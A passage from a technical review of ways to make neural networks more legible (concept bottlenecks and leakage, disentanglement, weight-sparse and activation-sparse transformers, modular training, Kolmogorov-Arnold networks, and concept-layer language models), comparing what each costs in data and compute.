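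where $r$ is the amount of noise in the concepts (its variance) divided by the amount in the answer. Suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 input numbers. If the concepts have a tenth of the answer's noise, the ratio is at most 0.10, and if they are equally noisy it is at most about 0.5. Excess error in this setting falls in proportion to the number of examples, so these are also data ratios. The formula assumes that the concepts contain everything relevant to the answer. If they leave something out, the bottleneck's error stops falling at some point however much data it gets.

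Changing the test can also change which model looks better. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background during training, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard model got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Black wings occur in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes a network that learns to recognise them less likely to rely on the background.

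### Counting the labels

The sequential bottleneck model needed a quarter of the X-rays but 2.75 times as many labels as the standard model. The standard model uses all 21,340 training X-rays, with one grade each. The bottleneck model uses about 5,335, each with ten concept labels and one grade, for a total of about 58,685 labels.

Even that figure depends on which labels are counted. Radiologists had assessed 18 concepts, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were almost always absent, because including them made the grades less accurate. A developer who had paid for all 18 before learning this would have a label ratio of 4.75. But many of the zeros in the concept labels took no labelling work, because no radiologist had looked for those features.

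The bottleneck saves money if one concept label costs less than 30% as much as an X-ray and its grade together, because adding ten concept labels to each X-ray is then cheaper than collecting four times as many X-rays with grades alone. Koh and colleagues argue that this may often be true in medicine, where a new image can require an invasive procedure but a doctor already looking at one can note a few more features at little cost. Photographs from the internet cost almost nothing, so the argument mostly does not apply to them.

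### Letting information past the bottleneck

Opsahl and Antun wanted models that learn from little data, and gave up on legibility. Their hybrid models have a side channel next to the concept layer. They tested these models on ConceptShapes, a set of artificial pictures that each contain two shapes. The class is the pair of shapes, such as a triangle and a rectangle. The nine concepts are features like colour, outline thickness and background stripes. Each class has its own typical set of these features, and each feature of a picture matches that set with a probability of 98%.

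With 50 to 250 pictures per class, the hybrids were generally more accurate than both an ordinary network and a strict bottleneck. Opsahl and Antun tuned each model separately at every data size, so this comparison is fairer than the one with X-rays. But the hybrids train on ten labels per picture instead of one. Even if a hybrid with 50 pictures per class matched the ordinary network with 250, it would have used twice as many labels. Together, the concepts are also a strong clue to the class by design, because all nine match its typical set in about 83% of pictures.

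Opsahl and Antun also made pictures in which the concepts were unrelated to the class. On these, the hybrids did no worse than the ordinary network, apparently because training gave the concept layer little weight. So the side channel protects against a poor choice of concepts, but a hybrid can then be accurate without using the part that people can read.

On the bird photographs the hybrids were again the most accurate, but none of the concept models had learned the attributes. For about half the images they got at least 15 of the 112 attributes wrong, roughly what guessing would produce. (Koh and colleagues did much better, perhaps because they retrained the whole image network while Opsahl and Antun kept most of theirs fixed.) Concept predictions this poor are unlikely to have made the hybrids more accurate, so the gain probably came from something else in the design or training.

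### Leakage

When Opsahl and Antun rounded every concept score on the bird data to 0 or 1, the strict bottleneck became much less accurate, so its species predictions had depended partly on the exact scores. For 57% of the bird images they tried, they could also change the species that a strict bottleneck predicted by making tiny changes to the pixels, without changing any of its yes-or-no concept predictions.

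In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contained no fours or fives, so the true answer to both was always "no" and a model limited to those answers could only guess. The researchers first trained the concept part without using the odd/even labels. A second network, then trained on the concept scores to predict odd or even, was right 69% of the time.

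This is possible because a score depends on how close an image is to the boundary between fours and everything else. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the two can get different scores even though neither is a 4. Random concepts, which divide the images arbitrarily, leaked in the same way, and the leakage grew as Mahinpei and colleagues added more of them. A bottleneck can therefore perform well with concepts that are irrelevant to its task.

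Leakage is stronger when concepts are missing and training is joint. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for the signs of only two of them. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. If the two known signs agree, the answer is certain, and if they differ, it depends on the third number. The known signs differ in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of the comparisons are ties, and the best AUC from the two signs alone is $1 - 0.25/2 = 0.875$. The bottleneck reached 0.999, so it must have encoded the third number in the scores for the first two. Adding a spare neuron for the missing concept did not reliably help, since the model often encoded the third number elsewhere.

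Rounding the scores removes much of this information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that on artificial data with uninformative concepts, rounding lowered accuracy from a high level to about 50%, which is what uninformative concepts should give. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding does not fully solve the problem, since even a fairly small set of meaningless rounded concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about the images.

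Leakage makes it hard to tell what produced the X-ray result. Independent training is a partial check, because its second part learns from the radiologists' labels and so cannot learn what the decimals mean. On the full data its error was 0.435, close to the standard model's 0.441, while the sequential model's was 0.418. Leakage could explain the sequential model's advantage, but the second part may also be adapting to the first part's mistakes, which is the reason Koh and colleagues give for sequential training. The figure of 25% of the data comes from the sequential model, so the same doubt applies to it.

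*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses only an incomplete list can't be accurate. With 22 of the bird attributes, an independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid that added 500 unnamed neurons identified 73.3% and predicted the attributes about equally well.

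An extra training loss penalised the hybrid for getting the species wrong when its concept scores were replaced with the true labels. This pushed the final layer to use the concept scores. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest final-layer weights in the hybrid and in the strict model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of these inputs, about as many as two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, the hybrid shared 2.0 with the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part supplies what the concepts lack and people can still correct each concept separately.

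This is good evidence that a leaky model can keep its concepts usable. The model as a whole still isn't legible, because nearly 26 percentage points of its accuracy came with unnamed neurons, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

### Separating factors without labels

Some researchers have tried to get readable structure without concept labels. A disentangled representation stores each factor of variation in a picture, such as an object's colour, size or position, in a separate number or small set of numbers. The usual method trains a network to compress pictures into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the pictures from that list, with a penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently. Many people expected later tasks to need fewer labelled examples, because a task that depends only on colour could be learned from one number.

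Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that independence alone isn't enough to find the true factors. Suppose colour and size are independent and both follow a bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree rotation, although each new axis mixes colour with size. Nothing in the data favours the original axes, so the choice has to come from a structural prior or labels.

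They then trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and tested how easily a simple classifier could recover the factors from each representation. To measure sample efficiency, they divided the classifier's accuracy with 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably do better on this measure. A follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion.

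That negative result is weaker than it looks because, as Locatello and colleagues point out, their methods did not reliably disentangle anything. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the random seed had a large effect. The efficiency measure is also flawed because it can give a higher score to a classifier that is less accurate with both amounts of data. A classifier that goes from 30% to 50% accuracy with more data scores 0.6, while one that goes from 45% to 90% scores 0.5.

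van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, found a benefit on a harder task. Their puzzles resemble those in IQ tests, with a grid of nine pictures, one of them missing, and six candidates to fill the gap. The solver has to notice, for example, that the pictures in each row share a colour. They trained 3,600 solvers on 360 representations, and the more disentangled representations led to higher accuracy early in training. Such puzzles require checking whether one factor stays the same while others change, which is easier if every factor has its own place. Recovering a single factor is a much simpler job, which may be why Locatello and colleagues saw no effect.

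The early advantage was clear up to about 20,000 training steps, or 640,000 puzzles, since each step used 32 new ones. After 100,000 steps and 3.2 million puzzles, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and how much of the picture the representation had preserved mattered more. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) found the same benefit with another way of learning the representations, again only with few examples. So on this task disentanglement seems to speed up learning without raising solvers' final accuracy. A practical problem is that the scores that identify a well-disentangled representation require knowing the true factors, so choosing one takes the labels that the method was supposed to avoid.

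More recent studies report larger savings, mostly in the sciences. *Causal Foundation Models* (2025) describes a model of starlight measurements that represents the star's properties separately from the instrument's. Predicting a property of the star from this representation took at most a tenth as many labelled examples as predicting it from an ordinary one. Like a convolution, the separation encodes something true about the data, since a star doesn't change when someone observes it through a different telescope. However, it labels only two parts of the representation and doesn't guarantee that people can interpret what is inside either.

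*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compares models of molecules by how well a simple probe can extract geometric information from their activations. The probe explained 30% of the variation for PaiNN with 50 labelled examples, and 26% for SchNet with 2,000. That is a data ratio below 0.025, but the two models differ in architecture, so the comparison has no matched control. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that on one image dataset its method kept 89.0% of its accuracy when the labels fell from 10,000 to 100, against 86.3% for the best rival. All the rivals are also disentanglement methods, so the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network.

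### Concepts extracted from a trained network

Looking for concepts in a network that has already learned the task takes much less labelling. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network, used a small labelled sample to find which of its layers best predicted each concept, and fitted a simple model from the concepts to the network's answers. For simple artificial shapes, 100 labelled images were enough. For the birds, they used 15 images per species, or 3,000 in total. However, the method starts only after the ordinary network has finished learning.

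Newer methods need no concept labels. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pretrained network, which it leaves unchanged. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, supplies thousands of candidate concepts. The method also trains an opaque classifier on the same pretrained network as a teacher. It builds a bottleneck one concept at a time. In each round it finds the inputs on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, identifies the parts of those inputs that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck, and adds the concept that best explains the remaining difference. On a dataset of ten everyday categories, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped the bottleneck recognise chainsaws. An automated system names the concepts at the end.

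Across six image datasets, AnyBottle's bottlenecks used 145 concepts on average and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. On a set of news articles, 94 concepts gave 90.4% accuracy, 0.2 points below the teacher. Espinosa Zarlenga observes that bottlenecks built without human concept labels still tend to perform worse than opaque networks. AnyBottle nearly closes that gap, at least against a teacher that uses the same pretrained network.

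AnyBottle matches a teacher, however, and Stammer and colleagues did not test whether it learns faster. They measured accuracy and the number of concepts, and did not vary the amount of training data. Its compute ratio to the teacher must be above 1, because it needs the finished teacher and then more training. The extra steps mostly take little compute, since each round retrains only a linear layer.

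Relying on a teacher also limits accuracy when the teacher is poor. On sentences from medical abstracts, one teacher was right only 28% of the time. AnyBottle reached 44%, but a simple classifier using the whole dictionary of features reached 71%, so the dictionary contained most of the useful information and the selection missed it. Stammer and colleagues add that if a teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it, although a person has a better chance of noticing the shortcut among 145 concepts than among thousands.

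## Controlled experiments with sparse weights and separate modules

Some experiments restrict a network's connections instead of using concept labels to restrict what one layer represents, so they need no labelling. Researchers force most connections to zero, or push them into separate clusters, then measure how much easier the network is to read and how much performance it has lost.

The best-known examples are the weight-sparse language models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI. One hypothesis about superposition is that a dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections. The team tried to train something like that larger network directly.

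### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, most with eight layers, trained on Python code. After every training step, all but the largest weights in magnitude in each matrix are set to zero. A zeroed weight can return if the next update makes it large enough to displace another. Training starts with all weights nonzero, and the fraction allowed to stay nonzero usually shrinks over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero.

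Gao and colleagues also added one dense part, an easily read table of which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

To measure legibility, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a list with one bracket or two, or working out from earlier code whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The algorithm gives every node (a neuron, or a single channel through which layers exchange information) an on/off switch, and freezes the nodes it switches off at their average value.

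The score is the number of connections left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons are both in the first layer. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of opening mark, and the "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

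The rest happens in an attention head, a component that lets a token collect information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key, which affects how much attention it gets, and a value, the information it passes on. Here the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and 20 other tokens get 0. The opening mark's share of the attention is then $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or about 95%, so the head copies the classifier's value almost unchanged to the end of the string. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

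The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found it without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand. The one that tracks a variable's type has 100 such connections, and they describe its algorithm only roughly. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work.

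The researchers could test their understanding of the bracket circuit. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, because more tokens lower the average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than a single bracket among 10. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result supports the explanation better than the circuit's small size does, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict a new failure.

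### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Much of that compute presumably goes into multiplying by zero. If a chip could skip every zero with no overhead, a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would need about a thousandth as many multiplications to process a token.

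Part of the problem is that current chips and software work best with dense matrices. On an Nvidia H100, the units specialised for multiplying dense matrices perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Weights with scattered zeros generally can't use the fast units, so in theory skipping the zeros saves time only if fewer than about one weight in 16 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that the actual threshold was about one in 100. The fast units can skip zeros that follow one regular pattern, with at least two in every four weights, but this at most doubles their speed.

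The training method is also inefficient. Many neurons become permanently inactive, the search for the best weights to keep is inefficient, and much of the arithmetic remains dense even though the weights are sparse. Computing the outputs and passing the error backwards both use the sparse weights, so in principle they could skip the zeros. But working out how each weight should change means multiplying two dense matrices, because any zeroed weight might need to be restored. These three computations normally take about equal amounts of arithmetic, so even if the first two took none, training would still need about a third of the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues expect that an approximation could reduce the work of the third computation, or that it could be spread over many steps.

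They consider the wiring needed for sparse weights a fundamental obstacle. A chip can move a dense block of weights as a unit, but it has to send each scattered weight to its own arithmetic circuit, and the wiring takes up space that could hold more circuits. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would therefore do less arithmetic in the same area. They conclude that networks like theirs will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones, and that training the most capable models this way will be infeasible. They do not estimate how much of the factor of 100 to 1,000 would remain after every possible improvement.

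They did not measure the data ratio, and we can't infer it from these results. They found that training on more tokens made the models more capable, as measured by lower loss, but generally made them less legible because their circuits were larger.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways around the inefficiency: developing more efficient training methods and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues took a first step toward extraction by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The dense model needs no more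 compute than before, but the sparse model adds its own. They mainly hope to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and learn from it how such models work in general.

### Why a wider model helped

Gao and colleagues found that removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its loss higher. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both capability and legibility improved.

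Capability improves because the wider model can represent everything the narrower one can, by leaving the extra neurons unconnected, and its connections can go in more places. Specifying which positions a million nonzero weights occupy takes about 4.7 million bits when there are 10 million possible positions, and about 8.1 million bits when there are 100 million. The wiring pattern can therefore hold more information even though the number of nonzero weights is the same.

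Legibility improves because the same number of connections is spread across more neurons. If 10,000 connections feed 1,000 neurons, each neuron has ten inputs on average. With 4,000 neurons, the average falls to 2.5. More neurons also reduce the need for superposition.

The extra width takes a lot of compute on present hardware, and even with it, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes this as a challenge.

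### Whether the circuits describe the model

A small circuit is only useful if the complete model works the same way. A 2026 replication, which trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories, found reasons to doubt that it does. The sparse models again had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, though the difference was less consistent on the third. But the pruning algorithm could also find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model would not have learned this rule from the stories, yet about 30 nodes were enough to get more than 95% of cases right, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing between "he" and "she".

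Another test used sentences that mention two people and end with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. The pruning algorithm ran only on sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender also gives the right answer. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong because they relied on this shortcut, which the full model did not.

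The replication set unused nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The string and bracket circuits also had checks that the replication's circuits lacked, such as the successful prediction about long lists. Still, a pruning algorithm that can build a circuit for nonsense is a poor measure of legibility, and it is unclear whether the 16-fold difference would hold under a stricter method.

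Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem in transformers that predict steps of simple logical proofs. They compared circuits in a dense model with circuits in a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models seemed to use many of the same attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to chance. So whether the sparse model can explain the dense one depends partly on how researchers extract and compare the circuits.

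The experiment also compares models at equal data, since all the supervised models trained on 5 billion tokens. The 75% sparse model stayed accurate when the proofs came in a narrow range of formats. Accuracy fell with more varied formats, especially at 75% sparsity.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each weight matters, without pruning. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function describing those places, for example "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test the description, they restored the weight only where the function applied, and then only where it didn't. A good description had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, leave at most 25% to all other places, and apply to no more than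 half of the text. It also had to hold up reliably across ten new text samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models come from the replication and have the same architecture, so they are the best-controlled pair. Sparsity made weights about six times as likely to have a reliable description. In the sparse models, the weights with the largest effects were even more likely to have one, and about a quarter of them did.

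This supports the claim that sparse training itself makes models more legible, whatever the faults of the pruning algorithm. But most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable description. Some may have roles that the method can't express, since its functions depend only on a few neighbouring tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also acknowledge that knowing when a weight matters is different from knowing what it computes. They add that most parameters in a sparse model are explained if you include the zeros, but that would be true of any model that is 99% zeros, even if nobody could explain the other 1%.

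### Sparse activity instead of sparse wiring

Limiting how many neurons are active at once hinders learning much less than removing connections does. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories and, in each layer, set all but the few most active neurons to zero. In the restricted blocks of their main model, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active on any token.

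They measured legibility by having a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, while a dense model with the same loss scored 0.605. Making the dense model as wide as the sparse one raised its score only to 0.667, so most of the improvement came from the sparsity.

All the models trained on the same 4.9 billion tokens, so the sparse model had a data ratio of about 1 compared with the dense model of equal loss. It needed eight times as many neurons in the restricted blocks. Counting the attention weights as well, each layer has about 5.7 times as many weights as the dense model's, and the compute ratio for training should be no more than roughly that if the software treats the zeros like other numbers. Software that skipped the silent neurons' outputs would reduce the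 arithmetic for a forward pass to about three times the dense model's. (Both figures leave out the layers that convert tokens to and from activations.)

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and fitted the loss with

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width, in multiples of 256 neurons, and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the blocks about 2.3 times as wide cancels this out. They take this as a sign that larger legible models need not perform worse. However, the formula comes from five-layer models and very simple text, and in the widest models with the fewest active neurons, more than a fifth of the neurons were dead.

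Legibility is also more limited than in a weight-sparse model. Each neuron tends to have a recognisable meaning but still has every connection it could have. Korznikov and colleagues found circuits with a median of 12 neurons for individual predictions, but they did so by setting the other neurons to zero, so the doubts about pruning apply too.

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, restricted activity only during training. Their model computes each prediction both normally and with only the most relevant neurons and attention units switched on, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. Afterwards they remove the switches, which leaves an ordinary transformer that runs at its usual speed. In models with only about 3 million parameters, they report smaller circuits and more specialised neurons without a significant loss of performance. The second computation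 increases the compute needed for training. The finished models had more overall activity than ordinary ones, even though their neurons were more specialised.

### Penalising long connections

Sparse wiring doesn't necessarily divide a network into modules. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, encouraged modules to form with a method they call brain-inspired modular training. In a brain, long connections take up space and energy, so neurons that work together tend to be close together. They gave each artificial neuron a position on a plane and added a penalty for long connections to the training loss:

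$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight on a connection of length 2 costs as much as a weight 20 times larger on a connection of length 0.1. From time to time, the method also swaps the positions of two neurons in the same layer if this shortens their connections. The swap leaves the network's output unchanged but can get training out of arrangements that small adjustments to the weights cannot fix.

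When trained to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, the network split into two separate parts without being given the grouping of the inputs. On an arithmetic task with remainders, it formed three modules, which seemed to vote on the answer and did not divide the problem into steps. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

The penalty had a small effect on classification accuracy but often made numerical predictions much less precise. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, a one-third increase in mistakes. Accuracy on three other classification tasks stayed at 100%. On three tasks with formulas, the loss rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, even though these formulas have a modular structure. This may be partly because the penalty discourages large weights even where the task needs them. Liu and colleagues did not measure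 how many examples or training steps each network needed to reach the same loss, so their results don't show how much the penalty slowed or sped up learning.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The agents moved around small grids, where they had to either reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, in two or three dimensions, or reach the correct one of two keys. As the penalty grew, the networks separated into modules for different directions of movement. Disabling one module in a three-dimensional network cut forward and backward moves by 83%.

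At the point where modules emerged, the success rate had fallen by 11.4% with obstacles in two dimensions, by 12.5% with obstacles in three, and by 0.8% with the keys. Training took 17% longer on average. The finished networks had 90.5%, 96.5% and 89% fewer parameters, respectively, so they should need much less computation to run.

The difference between the tasks may come from how well each one splits into horizontal and vertical parts. An agent approaching a key can handle the horizontal and vertical distances mostly separately. An obstacle to the right is dangerous only if it is also in the same row, so a module that controls horizontal movement also needs vertical information. In the obstacle environments, strongly penalised networks did respond less to obstacles and more to the goal. If this explanation is right, the lost performance comes from imposing a division that the task doesn't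 have.

The modular networks took 17% longer to train and still performed worse than the ordinary one, so matching it would take more than 1.17 times the compute, and possibly much more. However, Soligo and colleagues found a practical benefit in the video game Pong. They could see that the sparse network relied on the opponent's position, which would have caused problems against an opponent with a different strategy. They retrained the agent without that information, and its performance dropped only slightly.

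### Leaving a network to find its own modules

A modular network can learn faster if its modules match the task, but either the designer or the training process has to find that match. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested whether ordinary training finds it. They trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks made of 2 to 32 rules. Each example contains data and a label that identifies the rule to apply. For instance, if the data are 1 and 2, the answer is 3 when the rule is addition and 2 when it is multiplication.

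They compared a single undivided network with networks that had one module per rule. In one version, they used the rule labels to send each example to its own module. In another, the network had to learn how much each module should contribute, based on both the data and the label. An intermediate version used only the label for this decision, but still had to learn which module to use for which rule.

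The networks with the correct assignment usually performed best and also learned faster. Every training step used new examples, so learning in fewer steps meant learning from fewer examples. The advantage was large when there were many rules, but with only a few, the undivided network did about as well and sometimes better.

Networks that had to learn which module to use for each rule beat the undivided network only by a small margin. Training often left some modules unused while others handled several rules, a failure known as collapse, and this got worse as the number of rules increased. Basing the choice of module on the rule label alone helped but did not solve the problem. These networks could represent everything that the correctly assigned ones could, but training did not reach that solution, as with the modular networks of Boopathy and colleagues.

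Mittal and colleagues used the same generic training settings for all models instead of tuning each one, so better training might narrow the gap. They suggest adding pressures such as penalties for uneven module use, which developers of mixtures of experts already apply. But balanced use is not enough to make a model legible, because modules that share every rule equally are used equally, yet none has a recognisable function.

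For a real task, no one can supply the correct module assignment for all the data. The experiment therefore gives a rough upper limit on the benefit of modularity and shows that ordinary training achieves little of that benefit. It also separates the benefit of having modules from the benefit of knowing what they should do, and that knowledge is a form of supervision much like concept labels.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

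Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) make individual connections readable. Each connection applies its own learned curve to its input, where a connection in an ordinary fully connected network would multiply the input by a number. The next unit adds up the results. In a small KAN, a person can plot every curve and may recognise a sine or a parabola. "KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" (2024) claimed that the accuracy of KANs also improved faster with size than that of ordinary networks.

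Comparing networks by number of parameters favours KANs, because a KAN does more arithmetic per parameter. For the simplest curves in common use, a KAN connection has 9 parameters and takes about 204 operations to evaluate, compared with one parameter and two operations in an ordinary network. The KAN therefore uses about 23 operations per parameter instead of 2, in line with the estimates in *PowerMLP* (2024).

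*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks, matching them first by parameters and then by computation. With equal numbers of parameters, KANs were more accurate on seven of eight mathematical formulas. With equal computation, the two were roughly level, with KANs winning on two formulas and losing on one. Ordinary networks did better on all eight image datasets, on six of eight general machine-learning datasets, and on both audio datasets.

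Comparisons without matched budgets can favor either KANs or ordinary networks. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), which used 12 classification datasets, the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters as the ordinary networks. They always took more than 30 seconds to train, while the ordinary networks rarely took more than five. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best KAN was much smaller than the best ordinary network and trained significantly faster, but it was slightly less accurate.

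Yu and colleagues also looked for the source of the KANs' advantage on formulas. They replaced the usual fixed function in ordinary networks with the same kind of learned curve, and those networks matched or beat the KANs on every formula. These flexible curves suit smooth mathematical functions, and they help just as much in a network that does not put a separate one on each connection.

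## Scaling experiments with concept layers in language models

A single small experiment can't show whether the proportion of extra compute that legible models need rises or falls as models grow. Developers might accept a constant 20% more compute, but they won't accept a ratio that doubles with every generation of models. Guide Labs, a company that trains language models with a layer of named concepts, has made the most extensive attempt to measure this for concept supervision. Its team, Madsen and colleagues, trained families of small models with and without the layer, and then built Steerling-8B, a legible model with 8 billion parameters.

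### How the concept layer works

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$. In an ordinary language model, a final matrix converts $h$ directly into a score for every word or word piece the model could output. Madsen and colleagues insert a layer before this last step, which rewrites the hidden state as a sum of three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

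The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which have names and labels. Each has a learned direction, and the model gives it an activation between 0 and 1 for each token. The sum of the directions, weighted by their activations, is $\hat{k}$. The second part, $\hat{u}$, works the same way, but with 101,196 unknown concepts that the model has to discover without labels. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is what remains of $h$ after subtracting $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$.

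Because the final step is linear, the score of each possible token is the exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual. A score of 9 for "verdict" might consist of 5 from a concept for criminal trials, 3 from an unknown concept and 1 from the residual.

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The first is the usual language-modelling loss. The second, the concept loss, compares the known concepts with labels, which specify only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of roughly 150 tokens. The model therefore combines its activations $k_t$ for the tokens in a chunk into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

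$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \approx 0.93$, so one confident token is enough to bring it close to 1. The third loss trains the unknown concepts to reconstruct whatever the correct known concepts leave out, which leaves less for the residual to represent. The fourth penalises correlation between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, to stop the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones.

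Early in training, the model predicts concepts poorly, and having to predict text from those predictions would also encourage leakage. Madsen and colleagues therefore start by building $\hat{k}$ from the true labels in every case. They reduce the share of such cases to 50% during the main training run and to zero in a shorter run afterwards. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reducing the share to zero during the main run did not affect language performance, but it lowered the match between the concepts' directions and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

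### What the residual lets through

This layer restricts a model much less than a strict bottleneck does. Since the residual is whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. If one number in $h$ is 10 and the concepts account for 7, the residual supplies 3. If the concepts account for only 2, the residual supplies 8, and the final step still receives 10. So after training, the layer doesn't make the model's predictions worse. It can harm performance only during training, because the extra losses compete with language modelling, true labels sometimes replace the model's own concepts, and dropout randomly deletes parts of the residual to reduce the model's reliance on it.

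Madsen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the residual. Its loss was higher than that of the version with a residual throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, it scored about 0.31, compared with 0.36 with the residual. Guessing scores 0.25, so removing the residual cut the model's lead over chance by nearly half. They kept the residual, partly because they did not know how the penalty for removing it would grow with scale. Their scaling results therefore show how much a concept layer with a residual hurts performance, and a layer without one would hurt it more.

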